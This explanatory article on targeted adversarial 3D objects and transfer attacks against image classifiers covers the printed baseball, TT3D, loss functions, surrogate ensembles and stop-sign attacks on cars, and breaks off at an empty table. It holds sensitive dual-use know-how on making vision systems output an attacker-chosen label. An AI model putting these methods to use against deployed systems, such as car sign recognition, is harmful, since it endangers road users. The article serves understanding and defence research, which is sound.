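# Targeted adversarial 3D objects built from a few photographs

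## What is a targeted, transferable adversarial object?

An adversarial object is a physical or simulated object with colours, and sometimes a shape, altered to make an image-recognition model mislabel it. People can still recognise it. Adversarial objects are a type of adversarial example, an input that an attacker changes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples deals with flat digital images.

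A 3D-printed baseball is one of the earliest cases. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues picked "espresso" at random as the wrong label for it. They computed a colour pattern for the ball's surface, printed the ball on a commercial colour 3D printer and photographed it 100 times from many sides and heights. They tested the photographs on InceptionV3, a Google classifier that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV3 labelled 59 of them "espresso", gave another wrong label to 31 and got 10 right. It labelled an unaltered print of the ball correctly every time.

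The other wrong labels were often "coffee" or "bakery", so the pattern seems to have pushed the classifier towards espresso even when it didn't produce that label. In its own blog post, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix says the ball is classified as an espresso "at every angle", which overstates a result of 59 out of 100.

### From pixels to probabilities

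A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue), usually between 0 and 255. A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. In a lecture example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, the classifier takes a 32 by 32 pixel image, which is 3,072 numbers, and returns 10 class scores.

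Johnson (2022), in a lecture at the University of Michigan, shrinks the image to four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For the class "cat" the weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, which gives 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 = −97.9. The classifier then adds a constant for the class. The classes "dog" and "ship" have their own weights and constants.

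A score of −97.9 means little by itself. Logits can be negative and do not add up to one, as lecture slides from Western Washington University point out, so they are not yet probabilities. The usual remedy is a function called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker changes the image so that the third logit rises from 0 to 3 and the others stay the same, the third class's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.67 and that class becomes the classifier's answer. The attacker did not have to lower the logit of the right class.

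The attacker finds such a change by using the gradient of the score, a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel's value rises. In Johnson's example, the gradient of the cat score is the four weights. Raising the fourth pixel by 10 adds 20 to the score, and lowering the second by 10 adds 5. Moving all four pixels by 10, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 28.

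Anyone would notice the changes to a four-pixel image, but a real image gives the attacker far more numbers to change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image holds 150,528 numbers on a scale of 0 to 255, and an attack may change each number by at most 16. Many small changes that help the attack can add up to a large change in a logit.

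InceptionV3 stacks many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, so its gradient differs from image to image. Software can compute it for any given image all the same. The attacker computes the gradient for the chosen class, moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction, trims any change that has grown too large, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues write the goal of this search as

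$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y_t$ the class that the attacker wants and $\epsilon$ the limit on the size of the change.

### Targets, victims and success rates

An attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the model gives one wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, defines both in symbols. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives to $x$, and $\delta$ the attacker's change. An untargeted attack needs $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$, while a targeted attack needs $f(x+\delta) = y_t$, where $y_t$ is not the true class. The model gave the baseball the attacker's chosen label in 59% of photographs, and any wrong label in 90%. Targeted searches tend to take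 longer. Wang and colleagues, for example, give untargeted attacks 10 gradient steps and targeted ones 300 in their benchmark.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, they can't. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". White-box attacks are easier for the attacker, and NIST studies them mainly because they show how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. The black-box case is the realistic one for an attacker outside the company that runs the model.

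Some black-box attackers can send the model images and see the scores or labels it returns. Those who cannot have to rely on transfer, which is possible because an adversarial example made with one model often fools another. The model whose gradients the attacker uses is the surrogate, and the model on which the attacker tries the result is the victim. (Terminology varies between papers. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the victim the "target model", which can be confused with the target class, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic signs, classifies transfer attacks as gray-box.) A targeted attack transfers only if the victim gives the altered image the same chosen label that the surrogate gave it, so other wrong labels do not count.

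The baseball was a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues took their gradients from InceptionV3 and tested their photographs on the same model, so the result is evidence that an object can be targeted, but not that the effect transfers to a model the attacker had no access to.

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists seven earlier attacks that used 3D objects. Two were targeted and four were transferable, but none was both. The paper's method, TT3D, builds a 3D model from a few photographs and alters it so that classifiers not used in making it give it a chosen label. In one case, the altered object was a piece of bread and the label was "stove". The paper presents TT3D as the first method to combine 3D objects, targeting and transfer.

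The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples the attacker made, while Gu and colleagues describe a "fooling rate" that divides only by those that had already fooled the surrogate. If 80 of 100 examples fool the surrogate, 40 of those 80 also fool the victim, and the other 20 fool neither, the attack success rate on the victim is 40% and the fooling rate is 50%.

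Whether an object fools a model can also depend on the viewpoint. Huang and colleagues render each object from 100 random views, calculate the share of views that the victim model labels as the target class, and average that share over all the objects. An average of 60% could mean that every object works from 60 of its 100 views, or that 60% of the objects work from every view and the rest from none.

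Untargeted success rates also need a baseline, because classifiers often mislabel unaltered objects. When Athalye and colleagues rendered ten unaltered 3D models from random viewpoints, InceptionV3 gave the right label in only 68.8% of views on average, so an attack that changed nothing would have had an untargeted success rate of about 31%. InceptionV3 gave these models the randomly chosen target label in only 0.01% of views, so a targeted success is rarely due to chance.

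### Meshes, textures and rendering

An attacker needs an editable digital model of the object. The common format is the textured mesh, a closed surface made of flat triangles joined at their corners, which are called vertices. Huang and colleagues write a mesh as three lists, $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{F})$. The list $\mathcal{V}$ holds the position of every vertex, $\mathcal{T}$ holds a red, green and blue value for every vertex, and $\mathcal{F}$ records which three vertices make up each triangle. A cube needs 8 vertices and 12 triangles, two for each face, while a realistic object needs thousands.

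The texture is the colour pattern on the object's surface, not its roughness. A mesh can store its texture as one colour per vertex, as in the list $\mathcal{T}$, or as a flat picture that wraps around the shape like a label around a tin. Changing the texture recolours the object, while moving the vertices changes its shape.

Rendering means computing the picture that a camera would take of the mesh, given the camera's position, the lights and the background. For each pixel the program works out which spot on the surface lies behind it and takes the colour from there. Athalye and colleagues observe that, once the pose and the lighting are fixed, a simple version of this is only multiplication and addition:

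$$\text{image} = Mx + b$$

where $x$ is the texture, $b$ is the background and $M$ is a table of how much each point of the texture contributes to each pixel. If a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture point and 30% from the point next to it, the table holds 0.7 and 0.3 in those places. A new pose needs a new $M$ and a new $b$.

The attacker can also use that table in reverse. The classifier's gradient shows how each pixel of the picture should change, and multiplying by the same 0.7 and 0.3 gives the change for each point of the texture. A renderer that can supply such a table is called a differentiable renderer. It lets the attacker take the same gradient steps as before, but on the object's texture instead of the pixels.

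### What the attacker does not control

In an attack on a digital image, the attacker gives the classifier the exact pixel values that the search produced. This makes the attack easy but fragile. The labsix post shows a photograph of a tabby cat, altered so that InceptionV3 labels it "guacamole". Rotating the picture slightly changes the label back to "tabby cat", because the alterations were fitted to particular pixels and the rotation moves them onto different ones.

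An object is normally subject to this sort of disturbance. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech make the general point that all the pixels of an image change when the camera moves. Whoever takes the photograph chooses the distance and the angle. The light and the background depend on the room, and the camera adds noise. Half of the ball faces away from the camera in any one picture, so whatever the attacker painted there has no effect. The attacker does not fully control the paint either, since Athalye and colleagues found that their printer's colours varied from one print to the next.

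The attacker chooses a texture $x$, but the classifier receives $t(x)$, where $t$ stands for everything that happens between the painted texture and the finished photograph. The attacker does not know which $t$ will occur. A useful adversarial object therefore needs a single texture that produces the chosen label for most of the likely $t$, which is a much harder requirement than a single altered image has to meet.

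It also changes what counts as a small alteration. An altered digital image can be compared with the original pixel by pixel, but people see an object's texture on the object, not laid out flat. Athalye and colleagues therefore limit the average visible difference between renderings of the object with the original and altered textures, rather than the difference between the textures themselves.

Physical attacks also often need larger alterations than digital ones, according to *The Outline of Deception*, because the shape distorts in the picture and the light varies. Athalye and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that an example generally needs a bigger change to survive a wider range of conditions. Wang and colleagues describe adversarial changes to digital images as often imperceptible, but that standard is too strict for objects. Some of Athalye and colleagues' examples are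 visibly altered, and their standard is that a person can still clearly tell what the object is.

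## Is a targeted attack more dangerous than an untargeted one?

Papers on targeted attacks tend to say briefly that they are more dangerous. Huang and colleagues call transferable targeted attacks a more severe threat in real applications. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), a study of targeted transfer with flat images, warns of models predicting "a chosen, highly dangerous target class". The argument is that a classifier is usually part of a larger system, such as a car or an alarm, that responds differently to different labels, so an attacker who picks the label also picks the response. Transfer lets the attacker do this to a system whose internals they have never seen.

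Both papers offer this as motivation. Their experiments measure how often the target label appears, not what it leads to.

### One wrong label in a thousand

Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so for any set of adversarial examples, the untargeted success rate is at least as high as the targeted rate. The 31 baseball photographs that received a wrong label other than the target count only as untargeted successes.

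*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of research on defences, points out that an untargeted attacker can always copy a targeted one. If a paper reports that a defended model holds up better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, its test is therefore faulty, probably because the search for adversarial examples got stuck. By this reasoning, the untargeted attacker is the stronger adversary because it has more ways to succeed.

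An untargeted attacker doesn't control which wrong label the classifier outputs. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so any image has 999 wrong labels. If an untargeted attack succeeded in 90% of views and was equally likely to produce each wrong label, it would produce a particular one in about 0.09% of views. A targeted attack that succeeded in only 10% of views would produce that label about 110 times as often.

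How likely an untargeted attack is to produce a useful label depends on how many labels suit the attacker. If 50 of the 999 wrong labels would do, a random error produces one of them about 5% of the time. A spam filter has only two classes, so any error produces the one wrong label, and targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

Real errors also tend to fall on labels similar to the true one. A classifier that gets a tabby cat wrong is far more likely to name another kind of cat than to answer "guacamole". Athalye and colleagues' baseline figures allow a rough check. InceptionV3 got 31% of views of unaltered models wrong. Spread evenly over 999 labels, those errors would put each wrong label in 0.03% of views, but the randomly chosen targets appeared in only 0.01%. A random target seldom resembles the object, so clustering would produce a shortfall like this one, though a share that small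 probably rests on a handful of views. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat targets that the model ranks low for the original image as the attacker's worst case. The 0.1% figure is therefore too low for labels close to the true one and too high for distant ones, such as "stove" for bread.

### When does the label matter?

Many attackers don't need the system to make a specific error. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who restreams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs the copyright filter to miss it. They also describe a group of people banned from a building, any one of whom needs to walk past the cameras without being recognized. Hiding a stop sign from a self-driving car is another example. In each case the attacker wants the system to miss something, and it doesn't matter what the system outputs instead.

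Other attacks work only if the model produces a specific output. A thief can unlock a stolen phone only if its face-recognition lock identifies them as the owner. A sound clip meant to open someone's front door through a voice assistant has to be recognized as the command to open it. Someone who wants cars to brake on an open road needs them to detect a stop sign where there isn't one. An attacker who wants a robot to make a particular movement, rather than merely fail, also needs a targeted attack.

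Some of the best-known examples don't clearly show that targeted attacks are more dangerous. *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, MIT CSAIL's news item about the baseball, suggests that the method could produce a bomb that a classifier labels a tomato. But any label that the scanner treats as harmless would work, and nearly all of the 1,000 classes qualify. The same team's printed turtle, which the classifier labelled "rifle", is a much better example of the danger of targeting. To cause a false weapons alarm, an attacker needs a weapon label, and few of the 999 possible errors would produce one.

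Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), define the risk from an attack as its probability multiplied by the victim's loss. An attacker who chooses the label can greatly increase that loss. The critics mostly dispute how probable an attack is.

### Cheaper ways to do the same harm

Gilmer and colleagues ask why an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign would make an adversarial version of the sign instead of knocking it over, putting a bag on it or covering it with a picture of another sign. Knocking the sign over works against every model in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas an adversarial sign may not work on the car's model. Covering the sign with a picture of another sign is, in effect, a targeted attack, so even an attacker who needs a particular label may not need an adversarial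 object.

The adversarial object has an advantage only where people must see one thing and the machine another. Gilmer and colleagues think such situations are rarer than they sound:

- At a checkpoint with a guard, an impostor would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which fools the guard too, than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.
- A number plate altered to dodge traffic fines may send the photograph to a human reviewer, who simply reads the plate.

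MIT CSAIL also cautions that disguising a bomb this way would be extremely difficult because airport scanners use X-rays, and its researchers knew of no evidence that anyone was using the technique. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples.

Part of this critique does not apply to 3D objects. Gilmer and colleagues aim mainly at defence papers that restrict the attacker to tiny changes in a given image, and they could find no real system where an attacker would have to obey that rule. The maker of an adversarial object doesn't obey it either, since people only have to recognise the object. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, also disagrees with its treatment of ordinary errors. He thinks the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat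 them and transfer them to other models. A printed object that transfers is designed to meet the last two of these criteria.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades.

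Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers conclude that a real attacker uses the easiest method that works.

This is decent evidence about phishing and weaker evidence about objects. The sample also misses any adversarial page that the detector confidently passed as safe, since it includes only the 9,000 pages the detector was unsure about. An incident database likewise includes only what somebody noticed. At the end of the presentation, the slide on whether real attackers compute gradients reads "We cannot prove it (yet)."

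More recent work still finds little evidence of adversarial attacks outside research. Raff and colleagues checked whether published cases of supposedly real-world attacks had happened outside research and with malicious intent, and often they had not. One of their eight case studies is a printed patch, worn on a hat, that defeats face recognition. The patch worked much less well on other recognition models, and a conspicuous sticker may draw the attention its wearer wants to avoid. They attribute the "lack of observed adversarial attacks in the wild" to the difficulty of white-box attacks. Yet they rate evasion without access to the model as "Realistic" for an average company, so they take the black-box threat more seriously than the white-box one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and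 colleagues for the absence of attackers who use gradients, but does not add a new search.

An attacker can make an adversarial example without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who succeeds by making random changes and keeping whichever works best. Attacks have also become easier since 2018. Huang and colleagues have published their code, and TT3D needs only a few photographs, where earlier methods needed a ready-made 3D model. But easier tools make an attack more likely only if somebody wants to carry it out, and for most of the cases above, putting a bag over the stop sign is easier still.

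### From a wrong label to a wrong action

The other criticism is that fooling a model may have no practical consequences. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three published methods for hiding a stop sign from a detector. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors still recognised them. They then used those detection rates in a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software, at speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The best attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign.

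The first attacks caused no violations in large part because they were not designed with a car in mind. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. One of the attacks hid the sign mainly beyond 20 metres, where the car did not yet need to detect it. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracking software had registered it before the car had to brake. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking and the sign's apparent size at each distance, the rate of violations rose by around 70% (presumably percentage points, as the earlier attacks had caused none).

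Tests on real cars also give a mixed answer. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed signs made without access to the model consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition under driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks of this kind on four recent cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They used three hiding attacks, two surrogate models, and stop and speed-limit signs, testing each car only on signs it could read, for a total of 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average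 of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

One likely reason is that the cars store signs they have detected. The researchers showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker therefore has to succeed only once to fake a sign to such a car, but has to succeed throughout the approach to hide one, because the car can store a sign after a single clear view.

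The difference is large. Suppose that the approach has $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack succeeds in each with probability $p$. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. These formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is unlikely for the same sign in the same light, so the real gap is probably smaller.

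Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version to two attacks from a single earlier paper, one that hides a stop sign and one that fakes one. The hiding attack had the higher success rate frame by frame. With memory included, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and faking 64.2%, averaged over six detectors that the attacks had not used.

Hiding a sign counts here as an untargeted attack, while faking a stop sign is targeted because it needs one particular label. The same memory that protects a car from hidden signs exposes it to fake ones, which is the strongest support for the claim that targeted attacks are more dangerous. This support is indirect because the researchers drove the commercial cars only past signs altered for hiding, and calculated the faking rates from detectors outside any car. An ordinary printed stop sign would also make the car detect a stop sign, so the adversarial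 version is worth making only if people on the road must not see one.

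## Why do targeted attacks seldom transfer between models?

Untargeted attacks often transfer from one model to another, but in the first large tests, targeted attacks almost never did. Whether a targeted attack transfers still depends heavily on the combination of surrogate and victim models. Researchers worked out the reasons mainly with flat digital images, because they can test thousands of them without printing anything.

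### Leaving one region and entering another

An image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A classifier divides that space into regions and gives every point in a region the same label. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region with the correct label, in any direction that works. A targeted attack has to move it into the region of one chosen label, and that region may be in a different place for the victim model than for the surrogate.

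In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared how well targeted and untargeted attacks transfer between five ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet). They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly and chose by hand a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one. They then made adversarial examples with one classifier at a time and tried them on the other four. The targeted examples always produced the target label on the classifier they were made with, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the others. Untargeted examples made in the same way fooled the other classifiers 61% to 95% of the time. Allowing larger changes to the images did not make the targeted examples transfer better.

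To look at the regions directly, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one at random. They recorded the label that each of five classifiers gave to every combination of the two. The region with the correct label had a similar boundary in all five, so a change that made one classifier mislabel the photograph tended to make the others mislabel it too. Beyond that region, the classifiers disagreed about the labels, and even the three ResNets differed. Each classifier gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on this plane. The test covered only one photograph and one plane through the space of possible images, but its results fit the success rates.

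The classifiers' gradients were also nearly at right angles to each other. If the attacker moves the image a distance $d$ along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's score changes by roughly

$$\Delta z_v \approx d \, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g_v$ is the victim's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.05, the attacker gets a twentieth of the rise that an equally long step along the victim's own gradient would give. This hampers untargeted attacks too, but they can afford it, because the region with the correct label is small and the image can leave it on any side.

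### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues guessed that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool yet another. They therefore searched for images that raised the average probability of the target label across four classifiers,

$$\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_t^{(i)}(x')\Big)$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the target, and then tested the images on the fifth.

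| Victim | Untargeted, one surrogate | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 11% |

The attacks transferred most often to the ResNets, probably because two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no surrogates with a closely related architecture and gave the target label much less often.

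The images made with four surrogates were also altered more, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 23 for a single surrogate. Since larger changes had not helped the single-surrogate attacks, the extra models probably account for most of the gain. Another plot supports this. For an image made without ResNet-101, the target regions of the four surrogates lined up, and ResNet-101 had a much smaller target region around nearly the same centre. An image well inside the overlap of four models' target regions has a fair chance of also being inside a fifth model's region.

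Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of 100 targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 2% received labels close to the target, compared with 18% of those made with four surrogates. For example, an image of a dogsled with the target "rose hip" was labelled "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The researchers judged by eye which labels were close enough, so these percentages are more subjective than those in the table. Most of the other images still misled Clarifai, which gave labels unrelated to the true one for 57% of the single-surrogate images and 76% of the four-surrogate ones.

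### The loss function and the number of steps

Attackers long borrowed their loss function, the quantity that the search tries to make small, from the training of classifiers. This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability. With the softmax function written out, the loss and its gradient on the target's logit $z_t$ are

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

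At the start of an attack, the surrogate might give the target a probability of 0.001, and the gradient is −0.999. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the gradient is −0.01, about a hundredth as large. The attack has then fooled the surrogate and nearly stops pushing, although the image may still be far from the target's region in the victim. Zhao and colleagues proposed dropping the softmax and using the logit alone:

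$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

This gradient stays at −1 however confident the surrogate becomes, so the attack can keep raising the logit for as long as it runs.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhao and colleagues' attacks move each pixel by a fixed amount and take only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The two losses also differ in direction. The chain rule gives the cross-entropy gradient for the whole image as

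$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

The factor $1-p_t$ does not affect the sign. The remaining terms push towards the target and away from the classes that the surrogate still ranks as its closest rivals. Another model may have different rivals, so part of this push may not help to fool it, whereas the logit loss pushes only towards the target. In line with this, Zhao and colleagues got consistently worse results from C&W, an older loss that compares the target's logit with that of its strongest rival.

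The logit margin attack is some evidence against this reading, because its loss still includes the rival classes and it does well anyway. One version divides the logits by the gap between the top two before applying cross-entropy. With two classes and logits of 20 and 10, the target's probability is 0.99995 and the gradient is almost zero. Dividing both logits by their gap of 10 gives 2 and 1, a probability of 0.73 and a gradient of −0.27. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compares the losses with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and four newer classifiers as victims. The average success rate was 3.1% with cross-entropy, 9.5% with the logit loss and 12.1% with the margin loss. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the logit and margin losses performed almost equally well. Cross-entropy is clearly the weakest of the three for flat images, though TT3D uses it for objects.

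Zhao and colleagues also found that researchers had been stopping targeted attacks too early. Untargeted attacks converge within a few steps, and studies of targeted attacks had copied the usual limit of 20 or fewer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the logit loss succeeded 29.3% of the time after 20 steps, 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300. Cross-entropy succeeded 26.9%, 39.4% and 42.6% of the time, so the two losses hardly differed at 20 steps. The limit also had no practical justification, since 300 steps took about three seconds per image on one graphics card.

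The choice of models still mattered more than the loss. After the same 300 steps with the logit loss, examples made with ResNet-50 succeeded 62.7% of the time on VGG-16, but examples made with VGG-16 succeeded only 11.2% of the time on ResNet-50. Transfer was poor both to and from Inception-v3, the classifier that the printed baseball fooled. Examples made with other models succeeded on it 0.9% to 9.4% of the time, and examples made with it succeeded on other models 2.9% to 5.3% of the time. Success also depended on the target class. When Zhao and colleagues changed the target from the class that the model ranked second for the original image to the class it ranked last, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 52.8% with the logit loss and from 89.9% to 25.1% with cross-entropy.

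### Overfitting to the surrogate

The more steps an attack takes against one surrogate, the more it can exploit patterns that only that surrogate responds to. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with models that learn accidental details of their training data and do badly on anything new. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the SU attack succeeded every time on its surrogate, ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16.

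The standard remedy is to vary the image during the search. Before each step, the attacker's program resizes the image by a random amount, pads it to fit, and then computes the gradient. The search therefore settles on patterns that still work when the image's size and position change. Zhao and colleagues tested three techniques separately. Random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer. Blurring the gradient, which imitates small shifts of the image, made little difference, as did momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. They suggest that resizing works better than blurring because it changes randomly at every step, while the blur stays fixed.

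*Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) goes further and uses 3D objects. The method is based on the observation that people recognise a picture printed on a cup or a pillow even when it is bent, unevenly lit and partly hidden. At each step, the program pastes the current adversarial image onto a randomly chosen object, renders it from a random angle and distance under random lighting, and adds a random background. The surrogate classifies the rendering, and a differentiable renderer carries the gradient back to the flat image. After the last step, the attacker keeps only the flat image.

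This raised the average success rate from 28.3%, for the best earlier combination of methods, to 47.0%, for a version that also averages gradients over nearby images and takes about a minute per image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, replacing random resizing with rendering raised the rate from 32.4% to 67.4%. The rate also depended heavily on the object. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, it was 64.1% for a pillow and 23.5% for a T-shirt. Even the version that averaged 47.0% reached at most 8.7% on two victims whose training had included adversarial examples.

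Byun and colleagues use the object as a tool for improving flat images, but their result should also be relevant to making adversarial objects. An attacker who makes one has to render it from many angles anyway, and that variety may help the attack transfer.

More recent methods vary the surrogate instead of the picture. *RaPA* (2025) removes some of the surrogate's parameters at random. Against classifiers designed very differently from the surrogate, this raised the average success rate from 33.3% to 45.0% when the surrogate was ResNet-50, and from 22.8% to 40.3% when it was DenseNet-121.

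### Why the changes resemble the target

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it towards a target class, with no limit on the size of the change. The finished images often showed recognisable features of the target, although the loss includes no measure of what the class looks like to people. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 gave these images the target label 84.1% of the time.

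They attribute this to classifiers using two kinds of feature. Some are faint patterns that help with classification but mean nothing to people. A small change can flip these patterns, and that can be enough for an untargeted attack to succeed. Others are robust features, such as characteristic shapes and textures, which different models learn because they distinguish the class. A targeted attack has to make an unknown model predict a specific class, so it can rely only on features that the model is likely to share with the surrogate, and people tend to recognise those features too.

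A second experiment supports this. Zhao and colleagues computed a single pattern for each target class, starting from a plain grey image, and added it to 1,000 different photographs. With the logit loss, VGG-16 gave the target label 65.9% of the time on average. The pattern contained enough features of the target class to override the content of most photographs. Inception-v3 gave the target label only 4.7% of the time, so the effect depends strongly on the model.

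Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, built the resemblance into the method. In their view, earlier attacks transferred badly because they relied on the surrogate's boundaries between classes, which differ from model to model. They trained a generator, a network that takes any photograph and outputs an altered version in one pass, using 50,000 assorted photographs and 1,300 of the target class. The training compares the surrogate's outputs for the altered photographs, $P'$, with its outputs for real photographs of the target, $Q$, and shrinks the gap between them in both directions:

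$$L = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P')$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A second term does the same for rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and a third matches how similar the images in a batch are to one another. The generator therefore learns what the target class looks like as a whole, rather than just pushing each image across a boundary.

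The generator succeeded 32.63% of the time with VGG19 as the surrogate and WideResNet as the victim. Naseer and colleagues put this at 16 times the rate of an attack that optimises each image separately. Much of that advantage came from comparing the generator with weak attacks. When Zhao and colleagues ran the logit attack for 300 steps, it reached 75.9% on DenseNet-121, against 79.6% for the generator, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for both. When they halved the permitted change to each pixel, the logit attack was ahead, 44.5% to 37.5%. The generator depends more on visible patterns of the target, which require larger pixel changes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* likewise finds that the generator's changes look more suspicious than those of step-by-step attacks, which look like noise. The attacker also has to train a new generator for every target class.

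If targeted attacks transfer through features that models share, a surrogate that relies more on those features should produce better attacks. One way to get such a surrogate is to make it slightly robust by training it on images with very small adversarial changes. It learns to ignore the most fragile patterns, so its gradients point more towards features that other models also use. Stronger adversarial training could reduce transfer by making the surrogate too different from an ordinary victim model. SASD-WS, an attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, instead retrains its surrogate until small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The attack succeeded 82.2% of the time on VGG-16.

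### Where targeted transfer stands

The same benchmark, from February 2026, shows that the methods have improved but their results are still uneven. The table gives targeted success rates for examples made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. VGG-16, like ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. Swin and ViT are transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare them.

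| Attack | Main idea | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
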